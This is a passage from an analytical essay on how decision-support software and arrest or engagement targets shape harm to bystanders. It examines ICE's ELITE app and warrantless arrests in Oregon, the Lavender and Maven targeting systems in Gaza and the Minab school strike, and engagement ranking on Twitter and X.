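The team's records made the arrest look more justified than it was. M-J-M-A- had entered the country on a valid temporary visa, but the team recorded that she had entered unlawfully. Its report also described the stop as "consensual". Anyone who later judged the operation from ICE's files alone would have counted her as a correctly identified target.

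Her lawyers went to court the same day, and ICE had released her by November 3.

### Eight arrests a day

At a hearing in December 2025, JB testified that his team had a verbal order to aim for eight arrests a day. The team had nine to twelve officers, according to Briefly's *ICE used arrest quotas and surveillance technology in Oregon immigration raids*. When asked whether he had met the quota, JB said he made as many lawful arrests as he could.

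The government's lawyer objected to the word "quota", but the judge overruled the objection. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, has repeatedly denied that officers have quotas. A target that carries no penalty is arguably different from a quota, and JB's testimony doesn't establish what would have happened to a team that missed its target.

Some evidence, however, suggests that senior officials pressed for more arrests. Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, has publicly set a goal of 3,000 arrests a day nationwide. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Report ICE directed to increase arrests to meet daily quotas* summarizes a January 2025 Washington Post story reporting that officials had told each field office to make 75 arrests a day and would hold managers accountable for missing the target. The next month, The Guardian reported that ICE had reassigned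 two senior officials because arrests and deportations were too slow.

If all seven people from the van counted as arrests, one traffic stop nearly met the team's target for the day. Finding seven named people at seven addresses would have taken much longer.

### Why the arrests were probably unlawful

M-J-M-A-'s case, *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, grew into a class action. ICE arrested her fellow plaintiff, Victor Cruz Gamez, on his way home from work on October 14, 2025. *Federal judge rules against DHS on warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon* (Carnahan, 2026) reports that he had a work permit and a pending visa application but spent three weeks in detention, and that a government lawyer later apologized to him.

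On February 4, 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered ICE to change its practices. He gave his reasons on February 27 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order* (2026). The order was a preliminary injunction, which protects people while a case continues. To grant it, he had to find that the plaintiffs would probably win, but the opinion is not a final judgment.

Techdirt's *Oregon Federal Judge Says ICE's Warrantless Arrests Are Illegal* quotes the opinion at length. An officer who has obtained a warrant in advance may arrest the person it names. Without a warrant, the officer needs probable cause to believe both of these things:

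1. The person is in the United States unlawfully.
2. The person is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant.

ICE can issue these warrants without asking a judge, so the requirement isn't very hard to meet when officers know whom they are looking for. A team that starts with a promising apartment complex has no names to put on a warrant and has to rely on the exception for people likely to escape.

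An address map is poor evidence that that exception applies. Someone with a settled home and a regular ride to work is easy to find, but those facts also suggest that officers could get a warrant and return the next day. A higher address score therefore weakens the case for arresting the person immediately. Officers may have other reasons to expect an escape, such as an attempt to run, but they must identify them before making the arrest. Bloomberg Tax's *Warrantless Immigration Arrests, Detention Blocked in Oregon* (2026) quotes Kasubhai's requirement that the information be "particular to the person to be arrested".

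Kasubhai found that officers had not made these individual judgments. One testified that after any warrantless arrest, he would create a warrant once the person reached an ICE office. The written accounts of the Woodburn arrests were identical. The officers had also speculated that the van might be involved in human smuggling, which the judge called a pretext. He found that ICE had really chosen Woodburn and similar towns because many farmworkers lived there.

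The government denied that ICE had a practice of arresting people this way and treated the cases before the court as coincidences. It didn't argue that such arrests were lawful. Its lawyers also pointed to a January 2026 memo in which ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape in every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what officers were doing.

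The injunction bars warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting officer first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape. ICE must also report on its warrantless arrests every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*.

### Rulings since February

The government appealed the injunction in April. In June, Kasubhai certified two classes, one of people arrested without a warrant and a narrower one of people whose risk of escape ICE never assessed. The government appealed that ruling too. According to Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*, the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to dismiss the second appeal because the government hadn't sought the required permission. The docket in Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* shows that in August Kasubhai refused to pause the case.

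On November 2, 2026, Kasubhai ruled that ICE had consistently failed to follow the injunction. The government had reported only 13 arrests without a proper warrant. He found "significantly more than 13" between February and August, because so many of ICE's warrants were invalid, according to OPB's *'This is sloppy work'* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers say there were hundreds.

Judge Kasubhai also found that one officer had lied in an arrest report by writing that he knew a man's immigration status before stopping him. Many other reports repeated the same wording, including a line that the officer was unaware of any ties the person had to the community. Kasubhai said officers had failed to do the simple work of finding out. He ordered the government to hand over all its arrest documents, along with body camera footage of arrests since September 1.

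These findings make ICE's records a poor basis for evaluating ELITE. Measuring how often the app led to a justified arrest requires knowing what officers knew before each stop, and the judge has questioned the truthfulness of every Oregon report of what they knew. Errors also tend to surface only when a detainee finds a lawyer. Kasubhai wrote that for each person who challenges an arrest and wins release, several others stay in detention or agree to leave the country.

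### How much the app explains

It is unclear whether ELITE led the team to the complex in Woodburn. JB said his team used the app in its Oregon operations, but the immediate instruction came from the Portland office, and the testimony doesn't show what that office's "intelligence" consisted of. The phrase "target rich" referred to vehicles, which officers had checked by license plate. Further evidence may emerge or may already be lost. In September 2026 Kasubhai allowed questioning about missing data from JB and any attempts to recover it.

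ICE also didn't need ELITE to operate this way, since workplaces with many immigrants are easy to identify without software. OPB's *Federal judge in Oregon orders recently arrested farmworker to remain in ICE* (2025) describes how agents stopped a van at 5:30 a.m. on August 7, 2025, as it carried farmworkers to a blueberry farm in the same valley. The account doesn't mention an app. Years earlier, according to an appeals court opinion by Judge Berzon, ICE had planned to use a search warrant for employment records to detain and question more than 200 workers at a single factory.

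A daily target could produce the same conduct, since a team that needs eight arrests has reason to look for a crowd, and so could a sudden increase in staff. ICE's forms document 1,174 arrests in Oregon from October to December 2025. The University of Washington's *New data on PNW immigration enforcement reveal powerful surge in late 2025* (2026) links this spike to agents sent to Portland from around the country. Agents new to an area would presumably find a map of possible targets especially useful, so the surge and the app may have reinforced each other.

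ICE has also made warrantless arrests outside Oregon. A judge in Illinois found that ICE had arrested 22 of 26 people without a warrant, in violation of an earlier settlement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *De facto warrantless arrests*. It isn't known whether ICE used ELITE in any of those arrests.

Most plausibly, the arrest target gave officers a reason to look for dense sites, and ELITE made those sites easier to find. That would make the app a contributing cause, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it contributed. Measuring its effect would require comparing teams with the same target and similar territory, some with the map and some without. ICE has published no such comparison.

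### Who counts as a bystander

According to The Washington Times (2026), the government's position is that officers should arrest people who are in the country illegally whenever they find them. ICE uses the term "collateral arrests" for arrests of people an operation wasn't looking for, but the government rejects the idea that these are a side effect. On this view, every deportable person is a proper target, and a crowded apartment complex is an efficient place to make arrests.

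If ICE's real objective is to deport as many people as possible, counting arrests isn't a bad proxy, and it would make sense to rank sites by deportable people found per hour. ELITE's map would still be a poor guide, because an immigration nexus doesn't make someone deportable. The calculation would also leave out h(a), the harm to everyone else.

The manual's aim of finding high-value targets implies that there are far more bystanders than targets. The bystanders would include most of the people in a van that officers stopped because of its registered owner.

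| Person | If every deportable person is a proper target | If only high-value targets are |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen whom officers stop because of a lead | Bystander | Bystander |
| Worker with a valid visa | Bystander | Bystander |
| Deportable farmworker with no criminal record | Target | Usually a bystander |
| Deportable person with a conviction for a violent crime | Target | Target |
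| Child who depends on a detained parent's wages | Bystander | Bystander |

Kasubhai's ruling concerns how ICE may arrest people, so it doesn't settle which view is right. It protects a deportable farmworker as much as a visa holder. ICE can unlawfully arrest someone the government is entitled to deport. One man from the August van, for example, had already been deported twice, and a judge ordered him to stay in custody.

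An old deportation order does not always make a detention lawful. OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025) describes a 22-year-old woman whom agents took from a van on its way to a holly farm that October. The government could call her a target because she had received a deportation order at 14, but Judge Ann Aiken ordered her release because the 90-day period for carrying it out had expired long before, leaving no lawful basis for holding her.

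Families and neighbors are bystanders on either view. Kasubhai wrote that ICE's practices were meant to frighten large numbers of people throughout Oregon. If he is right, the fear is part of the policy, and it affects some citizens and lawful residents who live near the places the app marks on its map.

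## Military target selection in Gaza and Iran

Armies use software to suggest whom or what to bomb, even though an air strike cannot be undone, whereas a judge can order ICE to release someone it arrested by mistake. Israeli officers say their army used a system called Lavender this way in Gaza. American forces were using another such system, the Maven Smart System, on the day missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Much of the evidence on both systems comes from anonymous officials, because neither military has published its records.

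### The law of targeting

The law of war places three duties on anyone who plans an attack. Distinction requires them to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target and keep civilian harm low. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties in detail. Israel and the United States never joined it, but both accept the basic duties as binding.

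The duties fit the earlier ranking model fairly well. The military advantage of a strike is v(a), and the harm to civilians is h(a). Planners use verification to judge how far to trust p(a), the chance that the target is what they think it is. But the law is looser than the model, because it forbids only excessive harm, while the model subtracts all harm.

The Protocol's rule on choosing between targets comes closer to the model. When targets offer a similar military advantage, planners must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. An army that ranks targets by ease breaks this rule whenever the easier of two equally useful targets has more civilians around it. Those civilians include a fighter's family, who don't become targets by living with him.

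### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* drew its description of the system from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The magazine also shared their accounts with The Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The officers had worked in the war, but outsiders haven't been able to check most of what they said.

By their account, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise the score. The army set the threshold for becoming a target, and in the first weeks of the war the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

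Before the war, the Israeli army bombed named individuals at home only if they were senior commanders, and officers researched each one. After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, the army extended these bombings to all members of the armed wings, however junior. Its analysts couldn't research that many people by hand.

The officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a few hundred names and finding about 90% correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. The 90% figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One officer complained that the people who trained the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. Rotterdam's welfare model had a similar fault, since its "yes fraud" label covered honest mistakes.

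The army also varied the cutoff score. One officer described constant pressure to supply more targets and said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when too few people scored high enough. Lower scores mean more mistakes, so the hit rate on those days was probably below 90%. ICE's team in Oregon, with its eight arrests a day, had a similar reason to accept weaker leads.

### Why the home is an easy target

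Another tool, Where's Daddy?, helped the army decide when to strike. According to The Conversation, it tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families.

"It's much easier to bomb a family's home," one officer told +972 Magazine. A militant on duty may be in a tunnel or a moving car, and the army has to find him before he goes somewhere else. His house doesn't move, records link it to his name, he returns to it most nights, and a pilot needs only its coordinates.

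In the model's terms, waiting until the target is home raises p(a) and lowers the effort, c(a). It also raises h(a), because his wife and children are most likely to be home at the same hours. Ease and exposure overlap almost completely here, whereas the extent of the overlap was unclear in most of the earlier cases.

The officers said the army used unguided bombs on junior militants because it didn't want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. These bombs added to the danger because they can bring down a whole building on everyone inside. The officers' explanation also implies that v(a), the value of killing these men, was low.

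The army reportedly allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. A limit like this doesn't distinguish between strikes that fall within it. With a limit of 15, an officer who considers only the limit has no reason to choose a strike on one junior militant that would probably kill no civilians over a strike on another that would probably kill 14.

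The number that officers compared with the limit was a rough estimate. According to +972 Magazine, software started with the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood that seemed to have fled. If half had left, a house that normally held ten people counted as five. But some houses stood empty while displaced families crowded into others, so the neighborhood average was a poor guide to how many people were in a particular house. The Australian government made the same kind of mistake in Robodebt when it spread a year's pay evenly across fortnights.

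Time also passed between the alert and the bomb. Officers described strikes that killed a family after the man himself had left.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement published by The Guardian. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it had cleared for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and officers to weigh the expected civilian harm before each strike. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

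Part of the dispute is about words, since a database can be a decision aid whether or not its owner calls it AI. But the denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the officers' description of a score from 1 to 100. The two sides also disagree about the rules. Longreads (2024) quotes +972 as saying that officers had "no requirement to thoroughly check" why the machine had chosen someone.

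Six officers are a small group, and people who talk to reporters may be unusually critical of what they saw. The army, however, has an interest in denying the story and hasn't released records that would settle it. The officers' accounts are detailed enough to take seriously, but the numbers in them are unverified.

### Software, casualty limits or hurried review

If the officers are right, the deaths could be due to the software, the casualty limits or the hurried review. To separate these causes, suppose an army bombs 100 homes. Each strike kills the targeted man and five of his relatives, and ten of the targeted men turn out not to be militants.

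| Change | Strikes | Wrongly identified men killed | Relatives killed | All bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| Army catches every misidentification and cancels those strikes | 90 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Army catches every misidentification and bombs other militants' homes instead | 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Army bombs half as many homes | 50 | 5 | 250 | 255 |
| Army forbids strikes expected to kill more than two civilians | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

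Perfect identification, whether by software or by reviewers, saves only 60 of the 510 bystanders if the army cancels the mistaken strikes, and 10 if it bombs other homes instead. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike allows all of the strikes, but lowering it to two stops them all. The army might then pursue the same men elsewhere and harm other people there, but it would have to stop bombing them among their families.

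The software matters mainly because it lets an army carry out more strikes. An army that can research only a few hundred people can't bomb thousands of homes, whatever its casualty limit. The Conversation reports that another Israeli system, Habsora, identified buildings to bomb "almost automatically", and that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

The casualty limits therefore seem to have mainly determined how many people each strike killed, while the software mainly determined how many strikes the army could carry out. Because these effects multiply, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the deaths. Either shortening the target list or forbidding officers to bomb families would greatly reduce the harm. Commanders set both the casualty limit and the cutoff score, so they can't fairly blame the software.

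### Twenty seconds per target

Hurried review probably mattered less in Gaza than the casualty limits, but it shows how little checking human approval can involve. Longreads quotes a source who said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Officers took a woman's name as a sign of error because the armed wings had no women. The check therefore caught women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not men.

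One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour per name, 18 or 19 people would need a year. An army that wanted thousands of targets within weeks had a strong incentive to choose the shorter check.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output too readily. The habit is easy to fall into because someone who approves everything from a tool that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, with no effort. Over a long shift, looking for the 10% that is wrong can feel pointless.

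But automation bias doesn't fully explain what the officers described. If the army never required them to examine the evidence, then approving names quickly was the policy, and 20 seconds gave them no time to question a name. Warning reviewers about automation bias would achieve little unless they had the time to investigate a name and the authority to reject it.

The officers also had few opportunities to learn from mistakes. The army normally assesses the damage after a strike, but according to +972 Magazine, it saved time by skipping this step for junior militants marked by Lavender. As a result, it often didn't know how many civilians had died or whether the strike had killed the intended man. The IRS learns the result of each audit, but an army that skips these assessments can't count either kind of bystander from its records.

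### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people who died there, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. At least 95 others were injured.

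The school was closing because the war had begun. Many of the bereaved parents say the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice of the closure. Many teachers who had stayed to get the children out also died.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Yet the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, according to an official quoted in an Associated Press investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In July members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't published them in late October.

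In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound.

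The planners may not have known they were aiming at a school. According to the UN mission, American forces relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, and didn't verify it adequately (The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission called the strike reckless because those forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting something civilian and went ahead. It described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

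The mission's findings aren't legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected them, but the responses quoted by Gulf News criticize the Human Rights Council and Iran without addressing whether anyone had verified the target.

### Maven's part in the strike

The Maven Smart System is an intelligence and command platform made by Palantir, which also built ELITE for ICE. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven during the Iran operation, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

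O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the platform helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He was not reporting the results of an inquiry.

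Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on every strike. That is compatible with Bloomberg's report, because a commander may have approved what Maven recommended. The public evidence doesn't show how closely anyone looked at this recommendation.

### What investigators have blamed

The first accounts attributed the strike to outdated information. In March, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that an American "targeting error" had led to the deaths. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cited a New York Times report that military investigators would probably blame outdated targeting information. On that view, the strike happened because people had failed to update a file, and the software played only an incidental part.

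Bloomberg's September report, which drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, gave a longer list of causes. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since AI was only one of several causes. Unlike the early accounts, though, the review seems to have examined why nobody caught the bad data.

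American military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although it was operating as a school, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Someone in the military may have known it was a school, since The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying it as one. The Decoder also mentions flaws in two Defense Intelligence Agency databases and a delayed move from one to the other.

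The UN mission puts more weight on the unverified report about a commander. Both accounts could be true, since a database might have marked the building as military and a tip about a commander might then have given planners a reason to strike it that day. Without the Pentagon's report, it isn't possible to say which mattered more.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, The Intercept (2026) reports. Officials said the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. According to an earlier article in The Intercept (2026), a Pentagon watchdog warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The watchdog also found that the center lacked a data platform for tracking civilian harm.

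The Pentagon office that oversees military AI was also understaffed. GAO found that it had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026, the month of the strike, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Some of the people no longer in these offices had been employed partly to find civilians near targets, though nobody has shown that a full staff in any of the offices would have noticed the school.

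### Whether Minab fits the pattern

Outdated data can lead to civilian deaths even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and that its databases still had the embassy at an old address. The Minab strike could be the same kind of error, with Maven only passing on what the database contained.

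Striking more targets makes such errors more likely, though. Suppose one in every 1,000 sites on a target list has come into civilian use since an analyst last checked it. An army that strikes 100 sites will probably hit none of these. One that strikes 1,000 in a day should expect to hit one, and one that strikes 13,000 in a month should expect to hit 13.

Rechecking the sites would prevent most of these errors, but if each check took two hours, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or a full day's work for 250 analysts. A commander who measures success by the number of targets struck will see that work as a delay. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, says the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

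Feldstein's description also counts against reading Minab as a pure case of favoring easy actions. If the targets are supposed to be high-value, the planners are paying some attention to v(a). No public evidence shows that Maven ranked sites by how easy they were to hit. Buildings with known coordinates are easier to bomb than truck-mounted missile launchers, but armies bombed buildings first long before they had such software.

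The role of speed is also uncertain. Armies usually choose the targets for the opening day of a war in advance. If this site had been on a list for months, analysts had time to recheck it, and the rush on February 28 didn't prevent them from doing so. Since the strike, the military has tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before an attack, which suggests that these reviews were a weak point. In that case, the staffing cuts would explain the failure to recheck the site better than the pace of the war would.

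Most plausibly, an outdated record caused the mistake, and an emphasis on volume, with few people assigned to protect civilians, made it less likely that anyone would catch it. That makes Minab a weaker example than Lavender, where officers described choosing homes specifically because they were easy to strike. The Pentagon could test this explanation by checking how many of its other targets had outdated records and whether analysts caught more of those errors when they had more time.

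Unlike most of the bystanders killed in Gaza, the children in Minab died because planners had misidentified the whole building, so correcting one record could have saved all of them.

### Whether such tools can protect civilians

Supporters of targeting software argue that it can make war less dangerous for civilians. A program can check a target against far more sources than an analyst can. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab, if the map showed it.

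Software also doesn't act out of anger. One Israeli officer told The Guardian that after October 7 they trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a reasonable argument for using software to identify militants. It is a much weaker argument when deciding whether to bomb a man's family along with him, because people set the casualty limit before the software scored anyone.

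After Minab, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also draws on more public information about civilian activity near its targets. But Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases, so a wrong label may remain there even after an analyst notices it.

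There is little evidence that these tools reduce harm. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and the technology has improved a great deal since. They also measure how well Maven recognizes objects in images, whereas the problem in Minab was knowing what a building was for. Researchers have tested language models in simulated targeting, but there seems to be no public comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without such tools.

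A lower error rate wouldn't guarantee fewer deaths. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but lets an army carry out five times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes grows to two and a half times what it was. An army that wants the software to protect civilians has to use some of the time it saves to check targets, rather than using all of it for more strikes.

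People also have to check the machine's recommendations. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question them. That is difficult while the military is cutting the staff who specialize in civilian harm. Zhang's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026.

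## Social media feeds and route-planning apps

Social media feeds and route-planning apps serve people who chose to use them, unlike the decision aids that police forces, tax agencies and armies use on people who would rather be left alone. The feeds and apps mostly work well enough that their users come back, but much of the harm falls on other people, such as a group that a popular post lies about or a family whose street has become a shortcut.

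### How a feed scores posts

A feed chooses which posts to put in front of a reader, who then decides what to read, answer or pass on. X, formerly Twitter, explains in the notes to its published code that a model predicts how likely the reader is to react to a post in various ways. The post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. The model covers 15 reactions, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering, but also blocking or reporting the author. If p₁ is the predicted chance of the first reaction and w₁ is its weight, the score is

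w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023, and *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, lists some of the weights the code gave to different kinds of engagement. A like counted as much as half a repost, a reply as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the author answered as much as 75 reposts.

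Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. The reader also has a 2% chance of liking a post that mocks the other party's voters, and a 2% chance of replying. The 2023 weights are 0.5 for a like and 27 for a reply. Ignoring other reactions, the photo scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27, or about 0.13, and the mocking post scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 27, or 0.55. The mocking post ranks well above the photo, even though the reader is a tenth as likely to like it, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

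All 15 predictions are about the reader. A post's score can fall if the reader is likely to block its author, but the voters mocked in the post can't lower its score and may never see it.

### Why platforms predict reactions

Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) explains why, drawing on a workshop with people from seven platforms.

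A platform records every reader's engagement immediately, but it has to ask people whether they were glad to have seen a post, and it can ask about only a small fraction of posts. Models can predict how everyone else would have answered, but one platform reported that these predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Slow effects are even harder to capture, because companies usually test a ranking change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and some effects reverse later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months. When Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for one group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, the results from the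 first few weeks would have misled the company even about its own interests, and a company's usual data would hardly show a slow change in how citizens regard one another.

Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform longer. When researchers gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, newest posts first, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

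Engagement is a decent proxy if a company's real objective is to bring people back. It is a worse proxy for what readers value, and worse still for what is good for everyone else. In the earlier ranking model, a reaction is a hit and its predicted likelihood is p(a). Showing one post takes the platform no more effort than showing another, so the easy posts are those that readily provoke a reaction. Facebook once asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and users rated the posts with the widest reach as bad more often than average.

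Platforms correct for some of this. Most add quality scores for things like clickbait or toxicity, which give h(a), the harm to bystanders, some weight. In 2021 Facebook also stopped using expected comments and shares to decide which political posts to promote.

### The people a post is about

The bystanders to a social media feed are the people whom a post attacks or misrepresents, and those who live with the effects of what others have read. Someone can be the subject of a false rumor without having an account. Readers are users of the feed, so a reader who comes away angry is not a bystander.

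Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of Facebook and Twitter which found that people shared posts about the opposing political side roughly twice as often as posts about their own.

The main experiments on feeds measured whether readers came to like the opposing political party less, which researchers call affective polarization. This is an indirect sign of harm to bystanders, since a group may suffer if millions of people think worse of it, but the experiments didn't measure what happens to the people the posts describe.

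### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

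The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (SD), which measures how much answers vary from tweet to tweet. As a rough guide, researchers often call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| What participants judged | Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
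| Hostility toward a political opponent | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's ranking chose political tweets that were angrier than those in the chronological feed and that readers wanted less. For tweets in general, readers slightly preferred the ranking's choices.

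One possible remedy is to rank tweets by what readers say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by ranking roughly 20 tweets for each reader according to that reader's stated preferences and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much hostility toward the other side.

Readers used their stated preferences to filter out insults aimed at themselves. Asking them what they want improves the estimate of v(a), a post's value to its reader, but does little to account for h(a), its harm to bystanders. The feed became much less hostile toward both sides when the researchers also considered the people being insulted, by using hostility to break ties between tweets that readers wanted equally.

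The study can't show whether the effects last, because participants reported their feelings right after reading each tweet. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension during the 2024 American election campaign. The extension reordered posts in their real feeds as the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds before the experiment changed them.

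Two trials ran in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 flagged posts a day. Both trials lasted ten days, with no changes to the feed for the first three.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals three or more years of change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are imprecise, and the true increase for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

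In surveys shown inside the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group reported more, but these differences had faded by the final survey. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X.

Removing hostile posts didn't measurably reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. Among political posts, those flagged as hostile didn't get more engagement than milder ones. But political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a feed that ranks by engagement may spread hostility partly because it promotes political posts.

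### Two experiments published in 2026

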